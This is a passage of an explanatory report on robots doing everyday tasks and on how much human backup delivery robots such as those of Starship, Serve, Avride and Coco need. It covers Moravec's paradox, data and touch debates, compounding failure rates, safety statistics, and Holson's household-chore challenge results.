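# Can robots match people at simple everyday tasks, and can delivery robots work without human backup?

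## What an everyday task asks of a robot, and how a delivery robot works

A delivery robot is a small battery-powered vehicle that carries a meal or a bag of groceries over the last mile or two to a customer, with no driver on board. Most travel on the pavement at about walking pace. Two of Skype's founders set up Starship Technologies, one of the earliest makers, in 2014. By 2026 delivery robots were running in parts of the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, put the American total at roughly 5,000 in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*. Over the same years, research groups and start-ups have built robots with arms that fold laundry or wipe tables, mostly in laboratories.

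Both kinds of machine face the difficulty of doing a task that almost any adult can do, in a place built for people. How far robots are from doing this as well as people is partly a scientific question. For delivery it is also a commercial one, because companies already sell the service and labour is their largest cost.

### One delivery, step by step

Delivering a meal on foot is not usually considered skilled work, but several of the steps are beyond any wheeled delivery robot. This is an example of what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find easy can be very hard for robots. A courier walks into a restaurant, finds the right bag among several on the counter and picks it up without crushing it. She steps round a pushchair on the pavement. At a crossing she waits and looks at the driver of a slowing car to judge whether he has seen her. When scaffolding blocks the pavement,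 she glances behind her and walks in the road to get past it. At the address she reads the names beside the bells, pulls a heavy door open with her free hand, climbs two flights of stairs and gives the food to whoever answers.

A delivery robot does only the middle part of a delivery, the drive from the restaurant to the customer's address. Serve Robotics, a Californian company, describes a robot's working day in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. The robot leaves a depot in the morning, accepts an order, drives to the restaurant, waits outside and messages the staff, who bring the food out and load it. It then drives to the address, where the customer meets it at the kerb, unlocks the lid with an app and takes the package. The robot does not have to pick up the bag, open the street door, climb the stairs or hand over the food. Rather than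 automating these steps, the company arranged the service so that a restaurant worker and the customer do them.

Other operators' robots also stay outside buildings. Toby Snuggs of Avride explains in *Autonomous Robot Deliveries*, a video by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, that the company's robot does not go inside, so the customer has to come out. In Philadelphia, it waits up to ten minutes for the customer, according to PhillyVoice's *Robots to invade Center City sidewalks* (2026). The Massachusetts university WPI told its students in *Starship Technologies launches robot food delivery service* that Starship's robots could not climb stairs or enter buildings. Such robots are therefore less useful than a courier to a customer who cannot easily get downstairs.

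Delivery robots mostly cross roads by themselves, but Serve Robotics lists crossings among the places where its remote supervisors may help. Avride counts about 20 street crossings per delivery in Jersey City, according to NJBIZ's *Uber Eats, Avride expand robot food delivery in Jersey City*. On a blocked pavement, the robot steers round a bin or a parked scooter, but it stops and alerts a person if the obstacle is a fallen tree, in Snuggs's example.

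A partial exception is Moxi, a hospital robot whose maker Serve bought in January 2026. Moxi rides in lifts and gets through secured doors by using badge readers. With a badge reader, the robot doesn't have to work the handle or push the door open, but few blocks of flats have a similar system that a delivery robot could use.

### Places, rates and three different claims

An *unstructured environment* is a place that nobody arranged for the robot and that changes without notice. A family kitchen is one, because people move things like the kettle from day to day. A fenced-off robot cell in a car factory is the opposite. An *open public setting* is an unstructured environment that anyone may enter, where the operator controls neither the people nor the objects. A pavement in central Philadelphia is an open public setting, but a family kitchen is not, because the household decides who comes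 in.

Many delivery robots started on university campuses, but sources disagree about how difficult campuses are for robots. Starship Technologies' chief executive, Ahti Heinla, called them "closed, controlled environments" when the company announced in June 2026 that it would leave American campuses for city grocery delivery. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) describes them as a chaotic proving ground. Both descriptions are partly right. Students on scooters are no easier to predict than anyone else, but campuses also offer predictable maps and cooperative facilities teams, according to Robotics & Automation News' *An update on the progress and challenges of autonomous ground-based delivery robots*. A good record on campus is therefore some evidence of how a robot will perform on city streets, though weaker evidence than a record from the streets themselves.

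The *operating area* is the set of places, hours and weather in which an operator allows its robots to run. Engineers call this the operating (or operational) design domain. When Uber Eats launched Avride's robots in Philadelphia in March 2026, the operating area was Center City from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m., and Uber recommended trips under two miles. Weather can shrink the operating area from one day to the next. For example, Starship Technologies may suspend service after heavy snow until somebody has cleared the pavements.

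Many of the industry's terms make sense only in relation to this boundary. Serve and Starship both describe their robots as "Level 4", a grade from a scale engineers created for self-driving cars. Serve says this means its robots can run without people "for periods of time" inside the design domain, while Starship says it means its robots need little human interaction on each journey. By either explanation, a Level 4 robot might not be able to work in the next neighbourhood, and a person might still be watching it.

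The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot finished the whole task as the testers defined it. If a robot gets 20 tries at loading ten cups into a dishwasher and loads all ten on 15 of them, its success rate is 75 per cent. A try that ends with nine cups in the rack and one on the floor counts as a failure.

The *completion rate* is the share of dispatched deliveries that reach the customer, with or without human help. Suppose a company sends out 1,000 orders and 990 arrive, 150 of them after a person steered the robot for a while or lifted it off a kerb. The completion rate is 99 per cent, but only 84 per cent of the orders arrived without such help. Customers care about the completion rate, but anyone asking whether the robots could manage without human backup needs the 84 per cent figure.

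*Transfer* means doing a learned task with objects or in places that were not in the training data. A robot that learned to fold T-shirts on a laboratory table shows transfer if it can fold an unfamiliar jumper on somebody's bed. Delivery robots rarely face an equally hard test, because companies prepare each new city first, whereas a human courier new to a city can start on the first evening with a phone map. Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company, has its fleet drive around a new city for about a week to record pavements, ramps and obstacles, as Jones (2026) reported in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*.

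These terms make it easier to separate three claims that company announcements and news stories often run together: that a robot did a task once, that it does the task reliably in one place, and that it can do the task anywhere. A film is enough to show that a robot did a task once. When Uber and Avride staff sent a robot up and down one block of Race Street in Philadelphia for reporters, they showed that it could yield to pedestrians and get over uneven paving that day. To show that a robot is reliable in one place, testers need to count its attempts and failures over many ordinary days and record the human help it received. To support the claim that it can do the task anywhere, they would have to send it to places that its makers had neither picked nor mapped.

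Avride's *Delivery robot* page makes broad claims near the top and qualifies them further down. The company first promises total autonomy and work "in any condition: sun, rain, or snow". It later specifies "moderate rain and snow", says the robot handles marked crossings by itself, and says a remote team can take control in extraordinary situations. With these limits, the robot may be reliable within its operating area, which would be a real achievement, though not the same as being able to work anywhere.

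### How a pavement robot gets down a street

The work starts before the first delivery. Avride sends a single robot through a new area to map it, and every robot that joins later uses that map. Starship Technologies marks permitted crossing points on its maps along with the pavement routes, so a robot never has to choose where to cross. Coco's robots also practise in a digital replica of the city.

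On the street, the robot needs several kinds of sensor because each misses things that another can detect. Cameras give colour and detail, which the software needs to read a traffic light. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, works in the dark. Avride says its lidar has a range of 60 metres. Ultrasonic sensors detect things very close to the wheels, such as a child who falls over in front of the robot. Starship uses twelve cameras with radar and ultrasound, while Serve combines lidar, ultrasound and cameras.

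Next the robot has to work out where it is. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, enough to show a robot in the traffic lane when it is on the pavement. The software therefore corrects the estimate by comparing data from the cameras and other sensors with the stored map. Starship claims that its combination of computer vision and satellite positioning is accurate to the nearest inch.

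Neural networks then label what is around the robot. Serve Robotics says its models identify pavement surfaces, junctions, doorways, traffic signals, pedestrians and vehicles, among other things. The models also predict where each moving object will go, because the robot has to avoid the spot where an approaching pedestrian will be in two seconds.

Once the software has a position and a forecast, it can plan using the general route from the stored map. A second, local calculation picks the next few metres and repeats many times as people move. Under Starship's rules for close encounters, the robot slows down if an object is alongside and stops if one is in front.

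Crossing a road leaves a delivery robot the least margin for error. Starship's robot travels at about 4 miles per hour and can identify objects up to 200 feet (61 metres) away. At that speed it needs roughly four seconds to cross a seven-metre road. A car doing 30 miles per hour covers 61 metres in about four and a half seconds, so a car that was just out of range when the robot set off would arrive almost as the robot reached the far kerb. Understandably, the company has its robots stay put when in doubt. They will probably stay put even when a driver stops to let them cross, because they still detect the car. Avride says that its robots can tell when a driver is letting them cross, which is closer to what the courier does with a glance. The company's page includes no test of this.

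When the software cannot resolve a situation, the robot almost always stops. Robohub's *Delivery robots from Starship Technologies with Brad Templeton*, an early account of the idea, explains that a slow, light machine can halt in under a foot and does little harm by pausing in front of something confusing until a remote operator sorts it out. A car in fast traffic cannot do this. Serve adds a mechanical brake that stops the robot if the power or the computer fails. But even when a robot stops safely, the food remains undelivered and someone may have to get past the robot.

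The last part of the system is a way to call for human help. A Starship robot notifies a remote assistant whenever it stops, for any reason. A robot that drives into the wrong place without stopping sends no such alert, so Avride has added a second trigger for that case. Nefedov (2026), who heads Avride's delivery work, describes it in *Context is king*. Every few seconds, the robot sends a snapshot to a vision-language model, a large model that takes in pictures and produces text, running on remote servers. The engineers have given the model a list of situations to look for, such as a crime scene or wet cement that looks like ordinary pavement. If the model flags one, a person checks the live video. The model never steers the robot, because a delay or lost connection would then be dangerous. Nefedov gives no figures for how often the model misses a scene or raises a false alarm.

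In robots that handle objects, a related kind of model does control the movement. Developers train a *robot foundation model* on broad data from many tasks, then use it as it is or adapt it to control a robot. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into movements. Each output is a short stretch of motion that specifies how far to turn each joint and whether to close the gripper. The robot carries it out, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats until the task is over. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them made by people guiding the robots' arms. They hope this will produce transfer, since a model trained on thousands of cups may be able to handle an unfamiliar one.

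### The people a robot relies on

*Human backup* means all the people a robot depends on, who fall into four groups. An *intervention* is any time one of them changes what the robot does or physically helps it.

*Remote driving* means that a person continuously steers the robot from a distance over a video link. Coco relied on remote drivers for years, and in February 2026 it presented its Coco 2 model as ending that reliance. Serve's robots are designed to override a supervisor's command and brake if the supervisor steers them towards a collision.

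*Remote assistance* means that a person answers a robot's request for help while the robot keeps control of its own movement. At the fallen tree, the operator helps choose a way round and the robot does the driving. The distinction affects cost because a remote driver is occupied with one robot, while an assistant can serve several. Job titles don't reliably show which kind of work an operator does. Starship's "remote assistants" can also take over and navigate, and they are remote drivers while they do so.

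Companies are also vague about how closely anyone watches the robots. Starship Technologies says on the same page that a remote assistant constantly monitors its robots and that the assistants are on standby. Avride tells customers that its robots need no continuous oversight, but Snuggs says in the ASME video that remote operators are always monitoring them. These statements can all be true if one person tracks the status of many robots and opens a video feed only after an alert. None of the statements gives the number of robots per person.

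*Staff sent to the spot* handle problems that can't be fixed over a video link. Serve sends a team member when a robot is damaged or too low on battery to return, and Starship sends someone to collect a robot that has broken down. *Meet Dot*, the delivery platform DoorDash's page on its own robot, also mentions a local team for problems that remote operators cannot resolve. These staff have to be near the robots, so a company needs some in every city where it operates.

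*Restaurant workers, customers and strangers* are the last kind. The restaurant worker and the customer take part in every delivery by design. Strangers step in when something goes wrong, as when Jag Gonzalez found a robot face down on a pavement in Los Angeles, set it back on its wheels and sent it on its way. He told the reporter it was not his first. Much of this help is smaller, such as moving out of a robot's way. John Roberts, a Chicago resident, complained to MyJoyOnline that he and his family had to dodge a robot on their own street. A robot's log may well record such an encounter as undisturbed driving.

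Serve tells investors that it keeps people involved because robots that are safe and reliable without human intervention take substantially more time and capital to build than robots that can occasionally call on a person. It also says that all automated delivery robots still need some human involvement, including loading, maintenance and remote supervision.

### Who makes and runs them

Several delivery robot companies changed where they operate during 2026. Starship's departure left dozens of American campuses looking for a replacement, and Axios reports that Avride, which served four campuses the year before, is taking over 21 of Starship's. Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, signed a seven-year agreement with the caterer Sodexo. Food On Demand's *Uber, Avride roll out autonomous delivery in Northern Virginia* lists Avride's city service areas, and Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay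 for better city sidewalks?* names several of Coco's. DoorDash has taken its robot, Dot, from the Phoenix area to Fremont, California, according to Chain Store Age's *DoorDash brings proprietary delivery robot to new market*.

Some newer robots also travel on roads. Coco 2 can do 13 miles per hour on streets and in cycle lanes. DoorDash's *Building the Future of Autonomous Delivery*, a set of slides for Kentucky's legislators from August 2026, lists Dot's weight as 350 pounds and its top speed as 20 miles per hour. The argument that a robot can always just stop is weaker for such vehicles, because stopping in a traffic lane can itself cause a collision.

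The table lists the main makers in North America and Europe as of autumn 2026.

| Maker | Machine | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starship Technologies | Six-wheeled pavement robot | United States, Britain, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Czechia, Finland, Estonia |
| Serve Robotics | Pavement robot; Moxi, an indoor robot | US cities; hospitals (Moxi) |
| Avride | Four-wheeled pavement robot | Austin, Dallas, Philadelphia, Jersey City, Arlington (Virginia); about 25 US campuses |
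| Coco Robotics | Pavement robot; Coco 2 also uses streets and cycle lanes | Los Angeles area, Chicago, Miami, Jersey City, Helsinki; some US campuses |
| DoorDash | Dot, a small vehicle for roads, cycle lanes, pavements and driveways | Phoenix area; Fremont, California |
| Robot.com | Pavement robot | US campuses |
| Cartken | Pavement robot | US campuses |

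## Why simple tasks are hard for machines, and how small failure rates add up

### Moravec's paradox

The paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traced the remark to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to the computers that ran their reasoning programs. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster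 level, yet the best machine anyone could build to move the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Human ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. The reasoning that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought people were not much good at it. They hadn't noticed because they had no competition until computers came along, and they overlooked how good they were at seeing and moving because everybody can do it.

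These difficulties need not be permanent, and Moravec did not think they were. He expected robots that could manage stairs and handle most objects by about 2000 to 2010, once they had computers capable of a billion operations per second. Computers reached that speed on schedule, but the robots he expected did not appear, so slow hardware cannot have been the whole problem.

Ege Erdil (2024), formerly of the research group Epoch AI, estimates in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a single modern AI chip has about the raw processing power of a human brain. He accepts part of the evolutionary explanation but considers it inadequate, because basic communication is also an ancient skill and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that for a skill to be hard for machines, it must be old, and being better at it must also have brought a large advantage in survival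 or reproduction. Otherwise, natural selection would have done little to refine it.

Erdil also points out that the human genome is too small to store the skills themselves. He estimates that it holds about 400 megabytes, while the connections in a brain hold about 100 terabytes. Evolution can only have passed on a good learning method and a body to go with it. A child still has to learn to hold a cup, but she needs far less data than an AI system does. If this is right, engineers could make up for a worse learning method with much more data, as they did with language.

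Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, saying nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would involve rating a sample of all possible tasks by how hard each is for people and for machines, then checking whether tasks that are harder for one tend to be easier for the other. AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Anyone who leaves those out is bound to find a paradox in the tasks that remain. As a counterexample, Narayanan cites recognising objects in pictures, which was a standard case of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning brought a sudden improvement around 2012.

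This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law or assume that capable robot hands must be decades away. It matters less for the narrower claim about housework and deliveries. Using a key or turning a sock inside out is hard for today's robots, whether or not the paradox holds for other kinds of tasks.

### Are robots only short of data?

Physical Intelligence, which develops robot foundation models, thinks the gap will close as robots collect experience. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the paradox as a matter of "data sparsity". The web contains a lot of writing about chess and mathematics but almost nothing about how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. People know how to do this but can't put it into words, which also makes the movements hard to program. A robot therefore has to learn them from recordings of physical work, and few of these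 exist. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, an essay by the roboticist Chris Paxton on It Can Think, reports that Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year for its first model. By comparison, language models learn from trillions of words and word fragments.

The company has some experimental support for this view. It took a model that had already learned from many robot tasks and trained it further on household chores that an outsider had proposed, using less than nine hours of new recordings for most of them. The robots succeeded in about half of their attempts. A model that had learned from pictures and text but had no broad robot experience completed none of the tasks after the same extra training. This is good evidence that experience with one task helps with another, but much weaker evidence that more data will take robots from succeeding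 half the time to succeeding almost always.

Experts disagree about how much data that would take. In *π0.7* (April 2026), Physical Intelligence announced a newer model and claimed the first signs that it could recombine skills to do tasks that were not in its training data, such as using an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. BusinessGhana quoted Sergey Levine, one of the company's founders, as saying that once a model reaches this point, its capabilities rise "more than linearly" with the amount of data. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who had proposed the chores, is more pessimistic. He told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times more data. At that rate, if a chore on one table needs one week of recordings, the same chore on various tables would need ten weeks, and the step after that would need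 almost two years.

Some more recent announcements favour Levine. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that in August 2026 two start-ups, Generalist and Skild AI, each claimed that a new model could do an unfamiliar task after a single demonstration, but it gives no success rates for either. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, considers the problem of changed backgrounds more or less solved for his company's robots, but he said that a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip would still find it difficult to use one with buckles.

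### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and now make wheeled warehouse robots, thinks much of the industry is collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that machine learning succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language models after engineers converted the raw signal into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, cut the sound into slices of around 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed voices understandable. People had long recorded and transmitted sound, pictures and writing, so the tools already existed, but nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, store it and play it back.

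Brooks cites research on people to show how much hands depend on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. After the researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and needed about four times as long. Figure and Tesla, two makers of humanoid robots, have announced that they will train their machines on video of people doing chores, but video does not record how hard the fingers press.

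The match experiment only partly supports Brooks. The woman did eventually light the match. She could also still feel forces in the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with normal fingertips. The film shows that touch makes delicate handling much faster and more reliable, but not that such handling is impossible without it.

Brooks had quoted Holson's list of what robot training lacked, including a sense of touch and force feedback at the wrist. Holson has since partly changed his mind. He had expected that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. He told Scientific American that the model seems to learn to estimate force from the images, because a camera on the wrist is close enough to the fingers to show their rubber tips bending, or the knife flexing as it presses into the bread.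 Brooks's claim that visual data "alone can't possibly be enough" is therefore too strong, at least for these tasks.

Paxton replies that companies are already working on the problem. Figure's latest robot has touch sensors in its hands, and the home robot from the start-up 1X can measure forces through the artificial tendons that move it. These sensations are hard to relay to a person guiding the robot from a distance, so human demonstrations make poor use of them. Reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error, avoids this difficulty because no human teacher has to feel anything. But Paxton concedes that current vision-language-action models are bad at tasks that need even a short memory, and that touch would help most with grasping unfamiliar objects.

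Brooks may still be right about reliability. In one of the demonstrations with a key, the robot turned it to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI say this suggests that the robot had trained on those particular locks. A robot using cameras can evidently open a familiar lock some of the time, but it's much less clear that it could open an unfamiliar one 999 times in 1,000. The dispute matters little in practice for pavement robots today, because restaurant workers and customers load and unload them. It would matter to any company that wanted its robot to open a street door and carry the bag upstairs.

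### Why getting about is more forgiving than handling things

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed how well robots could do 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. Robots that travel were already in commercial use on streets, in warehouses and under water, while most robots that handle objects were still in the laboratory. The report gives three reasons for this difference: small position errors rarely matter when a robot is travelling, it has no contact forces to manage, and practice in simulation carries over better to the real world.

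A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without anyone noticing, but if its gripper is 10 centimetres off when it reaches for a glass, it misses the glass or knocks it over. Holson guessed from videos that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold a towel, but much too coarse to fit a key into a keyhole unless the robot can correct itself as it goes.

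Handling objects is harder for robots than moving around because objects respond to being touched. Brian Machado, who runs a robotics company called Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively simple for a robot because "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all behave differently when someone picks them up, and engineers have no general way to model this. Simulated practice is therefore less useful for learning to handle objects than for learning to drive. A robot can learn to go round a bin even if the simulation gets the pavement's friction slightly wrong, but if it gets the stiffness of a bag of crisps slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that crushes the real one.

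Mistakes are also easier to undo for a wheeled robot than for one that handles objects. A wheeled robot that drifts left can steer right a moment later, and one that is confused can stop and wait with all its options still open. A robot that drops an egg can't undo the mistake. Rivière and Denain note that mistakes in cooking are especially hard to fix because the food keeps cooking while the robot tries to correct them.

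Delivery robots do not always have much room for error. A ten-centimetre error matters a great deal at the edge of a kerb, and stopping can be dangerous halfway across a road, where wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck. In warehouses, by contrast, robots pick up thousands of kinds of object with a reliability that roboticists put at over 99 per cent, possibly 99.9, in interviews with Rivière and Denain. Companies can arrange a warehouse around the robot and keep it that way, and the robot can call a person when it meets an item it cannot handle. Companies cannot arrange a pavement like this, although it gives a robot more room for error than a kitchen does.

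### The long tail

Most of what happens on a pavement is routine, such as people walking towards the robot, parked bicycles and dogs. Engineers can prepare for these because they see them every day. The rest is the *long tail*, a huge number of situations that are each very unlikely but together quite common. Examples include a burst water main, a film crew and a mattress across the pavement.

Suppose there are 1,000 such situations, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring on any given trip. Then about 1 trip in 100 will involve one of them. A fleet making 7,000 deliveries a day would encounter about 70 a day, although it would see any particular one about once every two weeks.

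Now suppose that engineers study the fleet's first 100,000 trips, which take about two weeks, and fix every problem they find. The chance that a particular situation has not come up in that time is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37 per cent. So around 370 of the 1,000 situations have not yet come up, and the fleet will run into them about 26 times a day. In this example, the engineers would see nearly all the situations within five months. Real streets are harder, because many situations are far rarer than 1 in 100,000 and new ones keep appearing, such as a new kind of rental scooter.

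Understanding AI suggests such cases are perhaps the biggest obstacle to expanding driverless taxis. Waymo, the leading operator, runs them in 11 cities. Holson points out that its cars were on the road in 2009, fifteen years before he could buy a ride in one.

Human couriers meet the same rare situations, but they can apply what they already know. A courier who has never seen a mattress on the pavement still knows they can walk round it. This ability to transfer knowledge matters especially outside the laboratory, and Avride is trying to give its robots some of this general knowledge with its scene-checking model. Without it, a confused robot has to call for help, so how often robots meet rare situations largely determines how much human help a fleet needs.

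### What happens when steps multiply

Even routine steps cause trouble when there are enough of them. If a trip consists of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, and a failure at one step has no connection with failures at the others, the chance that the whole trip succeeds is

p^n

If a delivery trip has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the trip is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90 per cent. This means about one trip in ten fails.

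| Success at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

When failures are rare, the failure rate of a trip is about the failure rate of a step multiplied by the number of steps. If Avride's robots in Jersey City got each of the 20 or so crossings on a delivery right 99.9 per cent of the time, about 2 per cent of deliveries would still go wrong at a crossing. To bring this down to 0.2 per cent, the robots would need to get each crossing right 99.99 per cent of the time. Neither figure includes failures on the pavement.

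The same arithmetic makes laboratory results look further from everyday usefulness than they first seem. A robot that finishes a chore of ten equally hard steps 52 per cent of the time succeeds at about 94 per cent of the steps. To finish the chore 99 per cent of the time, it has to fail at 1 step in 1,000 instead of about 1 in 16, which means removing more than 98 per cent of its mistakes.

**Recovery.** The formula treats every failed step as the end of the trip, which is too harsh. Robots often notice a mistake and try again. If r is the share of failures that the robot puts right, the chance of getting through a step rises from p to

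p + (1 − p) × r

If a robot gets each step right on the first attempt 99 per cent of the time and recovers from 90 per cent of its failures, each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing a ten-step trip rises from about 90 per cent without recovery to 99 per cent with it. Improving recovery can therefore help as much as cutting first-attempt failures to a tenth. But recovery requires that the robot notice the failure, that the damage be reversible, and that a second attempt have a better chance than the first. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so retrying would not have helped.

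Help from a remote assistant or a stranger also raises r. If a robot completes each of ten steps 99 per cent of the time, and people rescue it from 98 per cent of its failures, it will complete 99.8 per cent of its deliveries, the same rate that Serve Robotics reports for its fleet. Without that help, it would complete 90 per cent. The step and rescue rates here are illustrative, not estimates of how Serve's robots perform.

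The steps of a trip are rarely independent. A dirty camera makes every crossing riskier, and a flat battery makes all the remaining steps fail. For a given failure rate per step, this clustering raises the share of trips that succeed, because the failures fall on fewer trips. Suppose a trip has ten steps, each with a 99 per cent success rate. If the steps were independent, 90.4 per cent of trips would succeed. If failures always came together, so that a trip went wrong at every step or at none, 99 per cent would succeed. If no two failures ever fell on the same trip, 90 per cent would succeed. The real figure must lie between 90 and 99 per cent.

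For a fleet, however, correlated failures are harder to manage. At 7,000 deliveries a day, a failure rate of 0.2 per cent means 14 failures a day on average. If they were independent, the daily number would almost always fall between 5 and 25, and the company could employ enough people to deal with them. But robots in one city share the same weather and mobile network, and often the same software. A month's 420 failures could all happen on one snowy day, leaving a company that had staffed for the average with hundreds of robots waiting for help at the same time.

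Robots of the same design can also share a hidden defect. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots for warehouses, found that several machines had begun to fall over when they crouched. According to Understanding AI, a circuit board in the leg flexed a little with use until crouching pulled a cable loose. When the robot stood up, the cable slid back into place and the leg worked perfectly. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a short trial would have missed it in every robot.

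### What a clean record proves

A company can reasonably be proud that its robots have never seriously injured anyone, but how much this proves about their safety depends on how many deliveries they have made.

Suppose that each delivery carries a probability f of a serious injury. The chance of making n deliveries without one is (1 − f)^n. Statisticians often ask how large f could be while still leaving a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives almost exactly

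f = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. It works well once n is above 30 or so. For a robot that has succeeded in 20 attempts out of 20, the exact bound is 14 per cent, so a perfect score in a small laboratory trial is compatible with failing one time in eight.

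A company therefore needs about three million deliveries without a serious injury to show that such injuries happen less than once per million deliveries. A fleet making 7,000 deliveries a day would take 14 months to reach that number. If one serious injury occurred along the way, the company would need about 4.7 million deliveries. The bound of one per million is the highest rate consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower.

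Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Measuring the actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving to settle the question before the cars went on sale.

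Pavement robots are much lighter and slower than cars, so they should cause fewer serious injuries. But the rarer these injuries are, the longer it takes to measure how often they happen. Measuring the rate of more common mishaps, such as blocking a wheelchair user or tipping over, takes far fewer deliveries, if somebody records them.

All of these calculations assume that f stays the same, which is rarely true of a robot fleet. Companies update their software often, and an update that fixes one problem can introduce another. If the fleet above received a major update every month, each version would make only about 210,000 deliveries. Even if none of them caused a serious injury, that would show only that the version's rate was below one serious injury per 70,000 deliveries. Data from different months can be combined only to the extent that the new software behaves like the old. Hardware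 changes too, if only by wearing out, as Agility's circuit boards did.

Suppose that two million of a company's three million injury-free deliveries took place on university campuses. If city streets are more dangerous, only the other million are direct evidence about cities, and the upper bound there rises from one injury per million deliveries to three. A new city raises the same problem, because its streets, weather and rare situations differ. Three million deliveries in Los Angeles would be little help in predicting how the robots cope with a frozen kerb in Chicago.

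Some old evidence is still useful after such a change. The robot's weight and top speed stay the same, and they limit how much harm it can do in any city. Engineers can also replay recorded scenes in simulation to check that new software handles them at least as well as the old version. But they can only replay what the fleet has already encountered, so this check is least informative about rare situations.

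## Trials of physical robots on household tasks

### Holson's fifteen chores

Benjie Holson was disappointed that robots kickboxed at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025, because he thought people mostly wanted robots that would do their chores. That September he published fifteen challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025). He demonstrated them himself and, for each one, promised a medal to the first robot to complete it.

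To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. These rules excluded several tricks that make robots look better on film. But a team could film as many attempts as it liked and submit the best one, so a medal shows that a robot did the chore once, not that it does it reliably.

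Robots completed 12 of the 15 tasks in about three months, faster than Holson had expected. He told Scientific American that he had expected a few bronze medals in the first month or two and had thought the hardest tasks might take a year or more.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
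| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with a spray bottle: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange without tools: unclaimed |
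| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the tasks, one more than the table shows. The extra task was probably peeling an orange. The company's robot did this with a metal tool, which broke the rules, and the company doesn't count it as a success.

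### Succeeding half the time

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published the results of trials in which a model trained on broad robot experience learned most of the chores from only a few hours of new recordings. Turning a sock inside out, for example, took about eight hours of recordings. The robots had simple pincer grippers.

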